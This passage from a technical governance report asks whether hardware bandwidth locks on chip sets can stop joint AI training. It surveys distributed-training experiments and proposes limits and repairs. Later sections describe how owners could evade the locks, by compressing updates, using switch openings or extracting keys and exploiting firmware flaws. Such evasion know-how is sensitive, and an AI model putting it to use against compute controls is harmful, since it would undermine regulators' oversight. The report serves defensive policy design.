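| 1,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 9,600 Gb/s | 24 Gb/s | 240 Gb/s |

The column for ordinary training assumes 16-bit gradients and an exchange at every step. Current equipment can handle even the largest figure there, since Epoch AI puts the total outside bandwidth of an NVL72 rack at 28,800 gigabits per second. Local-update training on 1,000 sets would need less than a thousandth of that, so a fixed set would have to slow the outside link by a factor of more than 1,200 to restrict such a run.

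Mixture-of-experts models need faster links than dense models of the same size because they compute with only some of their parameters for each token, but the sets still have to exchange updates to every parameter. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters, each training step finishes ten times sooner, so the link has to be ten times as fast. Llama 4 Behemoth, which according to Epoch AI has 2 trillion parameters and uses 288 billion at a time, would need a link about seven times as fast. Many frontier models are of this type, so the figures for dense models often understate how hard joint training would be.

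The formula also assumes that the sets are equally fast and that they train and communicate at the same time without either slowing the other. If the chips had to stop during each exchange, they would be idle half the time at the speeds in the table. Keeping them busy 90 per cent of the time would take links nine times as fast. B is the link speed of the whole set in each direction. If a central server did the averaging, each set would send one number per parameter and receive one, which would halve the traffic in each direction.

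The formula depends on the sets' combined compute, not on how many sets there are. If 9,000 sets of eight chips replaced 1,000 sets of 72, each set would still need 24 gigabits per second, despite having only a ninth of the chips, because every set has to exchange changes to the entire model. A given speed limit per set is therefore a much greater obstacle when the sets are small.

### Experiments from 2023 to 2026

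In the DiLoCo experiments of 2023, groups of chips could train for 500 steps between exchanges of updates. This cut bandwidth use 500-fold, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss in performance. Streaming DiLoCo later kept the infrequent exchanges, sent the updates as 4-bit numbers, and let training continue during each exchange. Epoch AI estimates that this combination needed a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

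In 2024, the company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, an early large training run over the internet. It trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of eight H100s. The groups trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then took about 8 minutes to exchange their changes to the model's weights in 8-bit form. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came from the same period and took a similar amount of compute. The comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that the slow links ruined the model.

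*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published by Google DeepMind in April 2026, provides the most careful comparison with ordinary training. In earlier versions of DiLoCo, all groups had to finish their steps before any could continue. In this version, a central synchroniser collects fragments of the model from whichever groups are ready, and the others catch up later. The paper covers dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models using up to 3.8 billion at a time. With eight groups, each exchanging every part of its model once every 24 steps, the results were about the same as with ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests and 58.8 per cent on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 per cent for ordinary training.

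*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also describes a test over real distances, in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a separate simulation of eight data centres, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

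The synchroniser in this system runs on ordinary processors, so it wouldn't need to belong to any fixed set. The groups can differ in speed, and Google has mixed two generations of TPU in one run, so an owner could combine old sets with new ones. Groups can also drop out for a while, so a set with a broken chip wouldn't hold up the rest.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published experiment to joint training by fixed sets, a run that trained a dense model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. The paper calls it the largest collaborative, globally distributed run as of March 2026. Volunteers joined and left freely, with up to 20 contributing at once and 16.9 on average. Each volunteer needed at least eight B200 GPUs, and so was much like a fixed set of eight chips linked to the others over the internet.

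The participants each trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged their changes to the model, repeating this cycle throughout training. They sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers, at 2 bits each, and used error feedback, which adds what was left out to later exchanges. Including the positions of the numbers sent, this was 146 times less data than sending every number at full precision. Exchanges took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time.

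Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres scored slightly lower, LLM360 K2 at 65.5 per cent and LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6 per cent. Both beat Covenant-72B on four other tests, including one of everyday reasoning where they scored 82.9 and 84.3 per cent against Covenant-72B's 80.6. They had also trained on more tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the data and training recipes differed. Matching LLaMA 2, a 2023 model, is also a modest achievement in 2026.

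| Experiment | Model size | Separate groups | Outside link | Traffic saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | About 400-fold | Chips busy 82% of the time |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, comparison tests | Up to 9 billion | 8 | Data-centre network | 236-fold in simulation | Level with ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, four regions | 12 billion | Four regions | 2–5 Gb/s | Not given | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
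| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | 500 Mb/s in, 110 Mb/s out | About 4,400-fold | Close to older models from data centres |

The savings for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are relative to exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step. They come from both exchanging data less often and sending less each time.

Not every run has gone well. Nous Research trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, with a method that exchanges compressed data after every step instead of letting groups work alone. Lidin and colleagues measured its MMLU score at 24.2 per cent, about the same as random guessing. They tested a checkpoint from the first run of a continuing project, so the slow links may not explain the low score.

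Covenant-72B's reported link speeds are also hard to reconcile with its reported exchange time of 70 seconds. Each participant's compressed change is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take 143 seconds, and downloading the changes from 19 others at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the speeds were in megabytes instead of megabits, which would make the links eight times as fast. Whichever unit is correct, a participant that spread its traffic over the whole 21-minute round would send only about 12 megabits per second and receive 236.

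In this scheme, each participant downloads everyone else's changes, so incoming traffic grows with the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, it would reach about 12 gigabits per second even at this level of compression. Sending the average instead would save less than expected, because each participant selects different numbers and the average therefore omits far fewer of them.

Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a single 72-chip set could do in 76 days. So the experiment shows that small sets could together match one large set, but it doesn't show that linking large sets would be enough to match a frontier data centre.

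### Quality as the number of sets grows

Joint training tends to become less efficient as more sets of chips take part. Epoch AI, citing the scaling study *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), estimates that going from one set to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run would need 1.6 times as much compute as ordinary training with ten sets, 3.8 times as much with 1,000 sets, and six times as much with 10,000.

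That penalty would be large but not prohibitive. A 90-day run on 1,000 sets would be equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of ordinary training instead of 5.6 × 10²⁶, which is still seven times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

Decoupled DiLoCo's results are more favourable with eight groups, where the loss in quality was close to zero. Longer training may partly explain the difference. With eight groups, a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than with ordinary training after 26 billion tokens, but slightly better after 1.3 trillion. With 16 groups and 26 billion tokens, its text score was 54.5 per cent, against 55.1 for ordinary training, and its image score was 33.6, against 38.2.

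One reason for the loss is that averaging the groups' changes shrinks them. The DeepMind team found that the changes from different groups were almost at right angles to one another in the space of possible parameters. Averaging M such changes of equal length gives a result that is shorter by a factor of √M. With 16 groups, the average is a quarter as long as each group's own change, and with 1,000 it would be about 1/32 as long. The team averaged the directions and lengths separately, then restored the length. With 16 groups, this raised the image score from 28.2 to 33.6 per cent. It doesn't recover information lost when the groups' changes cancel out, so it probably can't remove the whole penalty.

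Another approach is gossip, in which each group exchanges data with a few others at a time instead of waiting for an average over everyone. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) reports results competitive with DiLoCo's when groups take several steps between exchanges. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* splits the exchange into a part that runs during training and a part that groups must wait for, and keeps chips busier than plain DiLoCo on models of up to about a billion parameters. *SPICE* (2026) finds that sending fewer numbers to more peers gives better models than sending more numbers to fewer peers. Sending to more peers this way also limits the loss in quality as the number of model copies grows.

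All of this evidence comes from small numbers of groups. A thousand sets would be 50 times the maximum in Covenant-72B, and the penalty at that scale is a guess based on the change from one group to eight.

### Batch size

The link speed in the formula depends heavily on D, the number of tokens in each step. If D could grow in proportion to the number of sets, each set would need 240 megabits per second no matter how many others joined. But beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens in a step add little to what the model learns, and the owner would be better off taking more steps.

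With 1,000 sets and D at 40 million, each set receives 40,000 tokens per step. If passages are 2,048 tokens long, as they were for Covenant-72B, that is about 20 passages to divide among 72 chips. The chips might have too little work to run efficiently, so the example's figure of 40 per cent of peak speed could be optimistic.

However, a larger run could probably use larger batches. Epoch AI cites research in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, and extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion. By the same rule, a run on 110 trillion tokens could use batches of about 260 million. The speed required for 1,000 sets would then fall from 24 to 3.7 gigabits per second. It is unclear whether the rule holds for local-update training, where each group works alone on its small share of the batch.

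### Models that do not fit in one set

Local-update training requires each set to hold a complete copy of the model and everything needed to train it. With a standard optimiser, this takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for the gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. At that rate, a 72-chip set can hold about 840 billion parameters, before allowing for intermediate results.

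Covenant-72B's 72 billion parameters would take up 1.15 terabytes, about three quarters of the memory of eight B200s. Local-update training with error feedback also needs memory for the numbers not yet sent. Lidin and colleagues moved these numbers out of GPU memory while the chips were computing, and moved the optimiser's running averages out while the chips prepared an exchange.

An owner of 72-chip sets would start to run short of memory at around 100 sets. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best dense model for a 90-day run on 100 sets has about 680 billion parameters, which just fits in one set's memory. The best model for 1,000 sets has 2.2 trillion parameters, too many to fit. The owner could instead train an 840-billion-parameter model on more data, about 110 trillion tokens. A mixture-of-experts model faces the same limit, since all its parameters have to fit,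 not only those in use. DeepSeek-V3 would fit in a 72-chip set, but Llama 4 Behemoth would need 32 terabytes, more than the set has.

The alternative, called pipeline parallelism, is to divide each copy by layers among several sets, as in the earlier inference example. In training, each set also sends gradients back to the set whose results it received. The sets can't put off these exchanges for 100 steps, because data for every token must cross between them in both directions during every step.

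Consider two 72-chip sets sharing a dense model with a trillion parameters, where each token crosses the boundary as 20,000 16-bit numbers. The pair can process 24,000 tokens per second, so each set has to send

24,000 × 20,000 × 16 = 7.7 gigabits per second

Each set would also exchange changes with its counterparts in other pairs, but only for its half of the model. With ten sets, this exchange adds just 120 megabits per second, so dividing the model raises the total from 0.24 to 7.8 gigabits per second. With 1,000 sets, the exchange adds 12 gigabits per second, bringing the total to about 20, slightly less than the 24 required when each set holds a full copy. The extra traffic from dividing a model is therefore a serious burden only when there are few sets.

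Pipelines also need less communication relative to computation as models grow. Epoch AI explains that doubling a model's width doubles the data crossing each boundary but quadruples the computation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) makes the same point and mentions a public run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way. The company behind it, Pluralis Research, has compressed the traffic between layers by up to 100 times, which would reduce 7.7 gigabits per second to 77 megabits per second. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that gradients travelling backwards are harder to compress because errors accumulate from layer to layer.

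Researchers have also applied these methods to fine-tuning. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a system for internet links of hundreds of megabits per second that compresses the traffic between copies of the model and between its layers. It reports results equal to or better than those of uncompressed training when adapting published models. An owner of small sets could therefore fine-tune a model too large for any one set.

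### Does this make fixed sets ineffective?

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that it will catch up with the frontier this decade. It expects the main difficulty to be gathering enough chips, not bandwidth. The largest active network it found performed 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about as much as 12 of the 72-chip sets. At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, though their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training.

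An owner of fixed sets would not have this difficulty. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) identifies two new possibilities: large companies training across several clusters, and communities training over the internet. A company with 1,000 fixed sets would have as many chips as a large company, but the links between sets would be as slow as a community's. It would avoid many of the problems that volunteers face, because its hardware would be uniform, reliable and under its control, perhaps all in one building. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore weak evidence that fixed sets would work.

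*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that the effectiveness of fixed sets "may rapidly diminish" as distributed training improves. Its main evidence is Streaming DiLoCo, which achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The paper also warns that an owner could split a large run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit, which inspectors might find hard to detect.

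The figures support this conclusion for the higher of the two suggested outside limits, 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second. If that limit applied to a whole set, about 330 sets could train a dense model together under the formula's assumptions, performing 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. After the penalty extrapolated from Epoch AI's estimate, this would equal about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, or three times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the limit applied to each chip separately, it would hardly restrict joint training.

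The conclusion is premature for the lower suggested limit of 1 megabit per second. With the formula's values, ten sets would need 240 megabits per second. Covenant-72B exchanged about five times less data per parameter and step than those values assume, but ten sets using its level of compression would still need about 44 megabits per second. Using fewer bits per number will not reduce the data enough on its own. In DeepMind's tests, moving from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09 per cent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 per cent and 1 bit by 83 per cent. Covenant-72B could use 2-bit numbers because it sent only the largest changes and kept the remainder for later.

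However, the data exchanged per parameter per step fell about elevenfold between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. Two more improvements of that size would bring ten sets below even the lower limit, but nobody has yet shown that the model would keep its quality.

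## Is there an outside speed that allows inference but stops joint training?

For text services, some speed limits would allow inference and prevent large pretraining runs (pretraining is the long first stage of training, on large amounts of text). None of them would stop reinforcement learning, in which most of the chips only generate text. A busy 72-chip set sends about 3.2 megabits of answers per second, and one that only read prompts could take in 23. When ten such sets pretrain a dense model together, each needs 44 to 240 megabits per second, and when a thousand do, each needs at least 4.4 gigabits. A limit of 1 megabit per second would stop joint pretraining with current methods, but it would also slow an honest text service.

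### The gap on paper

The most complete published calculation is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. It uses Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s at one step every 6.2 seconds. Each group would need 131 gigabytes per second in each direction to send a full gradient and receive the average at every step. When serving the model, the same group would process about 40,000 prompt tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, which is enough to identify any token in the model's vocabulary, that is 85 kilobytes per second. Exchanging gradients therefore takes about 1.5 million times the bandwidth of receiving prompts.

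The paper then allows for training methods that send less data. It divides the gradient traffic by 100 for groups that exchange data only every 100 steps, and by another 100 for compression, which leaves 13.1 megabytes (105 megabits) per second. It suggests a limit of 1 megabit per second, which would make training about 100 times too slow but is still slightly above the 0.68 megabits per second that the prompts need.

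The training half of this estimate is still fairly accurate. It assumes a 10,000-fold cut in communication, which is more than Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, achieved (about 2,200-fold against the same 16-bit baseline). The inference half is more out of date, because a Blackwell set that writes 100,000 tokens per second needs 1.7 megabits per second even at 17 bits per token.

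The gap between the bandwidth needed for inference and for training is narrower when a model's layers are split among the groups. By the paper's figures, the numbers that represent a token between layers take about 31,000 times as many bits as the token itself, counting both directions. The paper considers an owner who claims to run inference on 128 groups but is training one very deep model across all of them. At 1 megabit per second, the owner could train on 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million per second in Llama's training.

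When pretraining uses separate copies of the model, the earlier bandwidth formula also gives the maximum joint work possible at a given outside speed and batch size, regardless of how many sets the owner has. At Covenant-72B's level of compression, every 4.4 megabits per second on each set's link supports one 72-chip set's worth of joint work.

| Outside limit per set | Text service | Time to load a 500 GB model | Most joint pretraining in 90 days |
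|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | Under a third of a busy set's answers | 46 days | No gain over one set |
| 25 Mb/s | All answers or all prompts | 44 hours | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 sets) |
| 100 Mb/s | As above, with room for images | 11 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁵ (23 sets) |
| 1 Gb/s | No practical limit on text | 67 minutes | 1.3 × 10²⁶ (230 sets) |
| 8 Gb/s | No practical limit on text | 8 minutes | 1.0 × 10²⁷ (1,800 sets) |

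The last column leaves out the loss of quality from joining many sets, and nobody has shown this compression working with more than 20 groups. For a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, the ceilings are ten times lower. But Covenant-72B's groups exchanged changes every 30 steps, and stretching the interval to 100 would more than triple the ceilings if the model kept its quality. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 500-step intervals worked for a model of 150 million parameters in the first DiLoCo experiments, but in a later test a model of 1.1 billion fell slightly behind ordinary training at 125 steps and further behind at 500.

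The table shows no sharp boundary. A regulator who only wants to prevent training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP could set the limit at 100 megabits per second and have some margin. Preventing another run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would require a limit of about 25 megabits per second, with no margin.

### What an honest user would lose

A limit of 25 megabits per second would barely slow most text inference. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a handful of racks could serve eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, and finds that memory, not the network, limits both reading prompts and writing answers. A single long document of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes, which takes only an eighth of a second to send at 25 megabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes more than three seconds and delays everyone else's traffic.

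Loading models is harder. At 1 megabit per second, the full Llama 3.1-405B would take about 75 days to load, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that this would make the chips unusable. It proposes a switch that opens the fast link occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. That may be reasonable where inspectors can watch the switch, but if the lock is built into the chip, the owner could use every opening to exchange training updates. Ten sets would take about 1,300 training steps between openings, many more than the experiments support, but the owner might still gain something by merging the separately trained copies. Opening the fast link only for incoming data would prevent this.

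Operators would also lose fast access to storage outside the set. According to *DualPath* (2026), a server in a standard NVIDIA design has a storage connection of up to 400 gigabits per second for datasets, saved models and stored context, separate from the network between GPUs. A fixed set would have to slow this connection too, because gradients could leave through it, so the operator would have to keep those files on drives inside the set.

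Some operators want to put the chips that process prompts and the chips that generate answers at different sites. For one such arrangement, with a 70-billion-parameter model, *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) predicts that GPUs would be busy 57 per cent of the time with a 100-gigabit link and 84 per cent with a 400-gigabit one. The project still has to test these predictions. Under any limit in the table, operators would have to keep both stages inside one set.

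The speed limit would most clearly restrict image and video services. At 25 megabits per second, a set could send about three one-megabyte images a second, or five video streams at 5 megabits per second each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting most groups to text and giving the rest extra oversight, or letting models accept images but produce only text. A company that sells video generation would need the extra oversight.

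### Reinforcement learning across many sets

Reinforcement learning now follows pretraining in the development of most leading models, especially those that reason at length before answering. An owner could divide it among fixed sets like this:

1. One set, the updater, sends the current parameters to all the others.
2. The other sets generate many attempts at each problem, such as a piece of mathematics or programming.
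3. A program checks each attempt and gives it a score.
4. The updater adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

Gradients occur only in the last step, and they stay inside the updater. The other sets receive prompts and parameters and return text.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of this kind that Prime Intellect organised over the internet, using a 32-billion-parameter model. A central cluster updated the model, and volunteers generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems per round. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of parameters took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The central cluster needed 21 or 22 minutes per round and was rarely idle, because volunteers could work with parameters two steps out of date while newer ones were being sent. Generating attempts used about 4.5 times as much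 compute as updating the model.

The volunteers sent back very little data. Even if each of the 4,096 attempts had been 10,000 tokens long, the longest target length in the run, the volunteers together would have sent about 164 megabytes per round, or 1 megabit per second.

The results show that the method works but give little evidence of how much it can improve a model. Compared with the starting model, the score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the starting model had already had extensive reinforcement learning, which left less to gain.

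In 2025, a limit of 25 megabits per second would still have been a serious obstacle, because 62 gigabytes would have taken five and a half hours to arrive. A newer method removes most of this obstacle. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 per cent of the parameters a chip uses do not change from one step to the next. The updater keeps precise values, but chips compute with 16-bit copies that hold only two or three significant digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's size usually disappears in the rounding, and reinforcement learning makes very small changes because larger ones destabilise it. The updater can therefore send only the values that differ after rounding, and the other chips end up with exactly the same copy as if it had sent them all.

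In live runs over the public internet, two 7-billion-parameter models, one for mathematics and one for programming, improved steadily with updates of about 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, a 130-fold reduction. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, with 50 seconds of work between updates, chips could stay busy 90 per cent of the time on a connection of about 0.2 gigabits per second, whereas sending the full 14 gigabytes each time would need 20 gigabits per second.

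Neither group of researchers considers fixed sets, but their figures allow a rough extrapolation. INTELLECT-2 made eight small adjustments per round, which together would change about twice as many parameters as a single one. At the same saving, each round's update for its 32-billion-parameter model would be about 1 gigabyte. Sending that over 22 minutes would take 6 megabits per second, well within an allowance for text inference. Even at 1 megabit per second, an update would take just over two hours, and an owner could complete about 1,000 rounds in 90 days. For a model with 500 billion parameters, the update would be about 15 gigabytes and take 82 minutes at 25 megabits per second. Miahi and Belilovsky tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so updates for larger models could be bigger than estimated here.

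Adding more generating sets need not increase the load on the updater's link. *ECHO-2* (2026) tested a system in which machines forward each update to one another in pieces. The time for an update to reach about 90 per cent of the machines stayed nearly constant as their number grew, although the updater's link ran at only 300 to 800 megabits per second. An owner of fixed sets could use ordinary servers outside the sets to forward updates, since the lock doesn't apply to those servers.

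The updating set is the main limit on how much computing power such a group can combine. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of compute, one updating set can keep four or five generating sets busy, so the group would have the power of five or six sets. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take a growing share of compute as problems get harder, because fewer attempts succeed and more are useless for training. If generation used 100 times as much compute as updating, one updating set could keep 100 generating sets busy.

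Alternatively, several sets could share the updating, but they would have to exchange much more data. Miahi and Belilovsky combined their method with DiLoCo on four updaters and matched DiLoCo's results in mathematics. Each updater of the 7-billion-parameter model sent 1.77 gigabytes per exchange, down from 30.5. The updaters exchanged data every four or eight steps, because with longer gaps the attempts would have come from an increasingly outdated model. At 25 megabits per second, each exchange would take more than nine minutes, and for a model of 500 billion parameters more than ten hours. An outside limit therefore still restricts updating a model across sets, even though it no longer restricts generating attempts.

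Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, and notes that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute. Fixed sets depend on the distinction more than most mechanisms do.

### Writing text for another model

An owner could also use many sets to generate text for training a model elsewhere. The sets would exchange no updates, and their traffic would be identical to a chatbot service's. At 100,000 tokens per second, one set generates 780 billion tokens in 90 days. Two sets could supply all the training tokens for the 68-billion-parameter model that a third set could train in that time.

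The third set would be no faster than before. But a model can learn more per token from a strong model's text, with worked solutions and the errors filtered out, than from web text, so the compute used to write it partly replaces compute that the lock makes unavailable. The model being trained could also be in a data centre without fixed sets, where the lock would not limit its size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that generating such data could come to take up most of the compute used in training, and that limits on links would not prevent this. Only an outside speed too slow for ordinary answers would prevent it.

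### Possible repairs

Researchers have proposed some of the following changes to the basic limit. The estimates of how each would affect fixed sets are this report's own, based on the example figures above.

The most promising change is to limit only outgoing data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends setting separate limits for each direction, with a very low outgoing speed for chips used to generate long written answers. At 4 megabits per second outwards and no limit inwards, a 72-chip set could send all its written answers, load a model in seconds and accept long documents, images and video, but it could not produce many images. In joint pretraining, an ordinary server could average the sets' changes to the model, so each set would have to send its own changes only once. Even then, the limit would hold the owner to about two sets' worth of joint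 work, compared with six at 25 megabits per second in both directions. Developers might also welcome the limit because a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy a 500-gigabyte model out of the set.

A limit on outgoing data does little to hinder reinforcement learning. The sets that generate attempts mostly receive data, and 4 megabits per second is enough to return those attempts. The limit does slow the updater if that machine also has the lock. It would then need about half an hour to send an update for a 32-billion-parameter model and eight and a half hours for a 500-billion-parameter one.

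A daily data allowance would limit the total data instead of the speed. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar, averaging the limit over several days. A busy set running around the clock produces 35 gigabytes of answers a day. Most services have quiet hours, so a regulator could often set the allowance lower than that without cutting off users at peak times. An allowance would cap pretraining at about the same level as a steady limit with the same daily total, but it would make the owner's work easier, because the sets could exchange changes in short bursts and wouldn't need to communicate while training. An allowance of 35 gigabytes would restrict an updater to about 35 updates a day for a 32-billion-parameter model, or two for a 500-billion-parameter model.

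Adding delay is the weakest of the repairs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest it for the connection to the host processor, where it would disrupt training that exchanges data many times per step. Between sets, it would mainly obstruct ordinary data parallelism, which a slow link already rules out. If every message took an extra second, a model split by layers across ten sets would lose about 18 seconds per step, which is tolerable if steps last two minutes. Local-update training can hide the delay completely. So can reinforcement learning, since Jaghouar and colleagues think the sets that generate outputs could use parameters four or five steps old, which at their pace is well over an hour. But a chatbot user would notice two extra seconds per answer, and an AI agent that called outside tools 200 times would lose nearly seven minutes.

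Smaller sets would widen the gap. A set of eight chips handles about a ninth of the text of a set of 72, so a regulator could lower its limit from 23 to 2.6 megabits per second without restricting prompts. The link speed needed for joint pretraining does not fall with the size of the set. About five sets could still work together usefully, but with eight chips each, they could perform at most 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days. Small sets also hinder reinforcement learning, as an eight-chip updater can hold only 93 billion parameters for full training. Its owner could instead train a small number of additional parameters, which would also make the updates smaller. Small sets also make inference less efficient and rule out inference on models too large for the set. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats that last effect as a possible aim, with groups of only four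 chips for a data centre whose operator wants to prove it is not running large models.

A limit on memory per set would rely instead on the difference between how much memory training and inference need. Full training takes about 16 bytes per parameter and inference can manage with one, so a set with only just enough memory to run a model cannot train it. No published proposal for fixed sets appears to include such a limit. It would hinder pretraining and the updater in reinforcement learning but still allow generation. However, it would also restrict memory, which inference needs most, because stored conversations compete with parameters for the same space. The limit would also have to cover the host processor's memory and drives, because an owner can move much of the data that training keeps in memory there, as Covenant-72B's participants did.

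The best combination is probably small sets with an outgoing limit. Eight-chip sets limited to sending 0.4 megabits per second would still deliver all their text answers. Joint pretraining would gain almost nothing over a single set, and an updater with a 93-billion-parameter model would need about 16 hours to send each update. The limit would not block text written for other models or attempts written for an updater outside the lock.

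### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

These figures are for the training methods of early 2026. Traffic fell elevenfold between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, over roughly 16 months. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if traffic kept falling at that rate, the outgoing limit of 4 megabits per second that now allows two sets' worth of joint work would allow 20 sets' worth by the middle of 2027 and 220 by the end of 2028, enough for 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A manufacturer that chose the limit today might not have the chips on sale before then.

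According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, better methods are unlikely to close the gap between gradients and text completely, but the limits would probably have to change over time. On a logarithmic scale, Covenant-72B's savings have already closed slightly more than half of the original 1.5-million-fold gap. Better algorithms also reduce the compute a model needs for a given ability, so even a limit that held joint training to the same number of FLOP would permit more capable models each year.

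Laws can adapt to this, but a speed limit built into a chip's circuits can't. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that an expert panel regularly revise compute thresholds, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of training. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update thresholds without a full vote in Parliament.

To lower the limit later, an authority would need a secure way to reach chips already in the owner's hands. O'Gara and colleagues list whether bandwidth limits can viably be changed remotely among their open questions. As with an adjustable cap, the higher speed would have to expire unless somebody renewed it. The manufacturer could at least ensure that the speed can only be lowered, for example with a row of fuses in which each burnt fuse halves it. A thief with the signing key could then never speed chips up, but could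 still do serious harm by slowing them down in a country whose hospitals or banks relied on them.

The chip could also lower its own limit on a schedule, without any messages, if it had a clock that the owner couldn't tamper with. But an elevenfold improvement every 16 months is about sixfold a year, so a limit that kept up would fall from 4 megabits per second to about 0.02 over a chip's three years of use, which is far too slow for a text service. Lowering the limit helps only if the limit starts well above the speed that inference needs, and a higher starting limit permits more joint training until it falls.

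## How could the lock be defeated?

An owner who finds the outside link too slow for training may try to break the lock instead. Attacks vary in difficulty, but the number of sets that one attack unlocks matters most to a regulator. Some attacks unlock a single set, while others unlock every set the manufacturer has sold. Bypassing the limiter on even one chip is serious, because that chip stays on its peers' lists of approved chips and can carry data in and out at full speed for the whole set.

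| Attack | What one success opens | Cost of opening another set |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a chip's private key or altering its limiter | That chip's set | About the same again |
| Breaking into an enclosure around a whole rack | That rack's set | About the same again |
| Finding a serious flaw in the firmware | Every set with that firmware | Very little |
| Stealing the key that signs firmware | Every set that accepts the key | Very little |
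| Stealing the key that signs lists of peers | Every set that accepts new lists | Very little |
| Hiding a weakness in the design or at the factory | Every set from that production run | Very little |
| Diverting chips before pairing | Only those chips, and only if their limiters are off | More diverted chips |

### Attacks on one chip at a time

O'Gara and colleagues expect attackers to target the root of trust, or tamper with the set in some other way, to connect extra chips. Stealing a chip's private key or altering its limiter probably requires physically tampering with the chip. Current chips' security features defend poorly against this because designers built them mainly to protect the user from outsiders. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

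Ansari divides attackers into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for flaws in firmware and in the logic of the checks. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use to infer its secrets, or disturb its voltage to make a check malfunction. States have laboratories that can probe a chip's wiring and edit its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to do this to thousands of chips.

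The equipment is getting cheaper, however. O'Gara and colleagues mention electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip. They also note that manufacturers need similar methods to find faults in their own products. Smaller features and more layers of wiring make attacks harder, but they also help hide malicious circuits from inspectors.

### Attacks on every set at once

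A firmware flaw can be far easier to exploit than a weakness in a single chip. Security researcher Rohlf (2024) gives the example of a memory error that lets an attacker run any code. Once someone finds it, the same attack works on every device. Ansari cites Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, as a warning because it has had repeated serious vulnerabilities.

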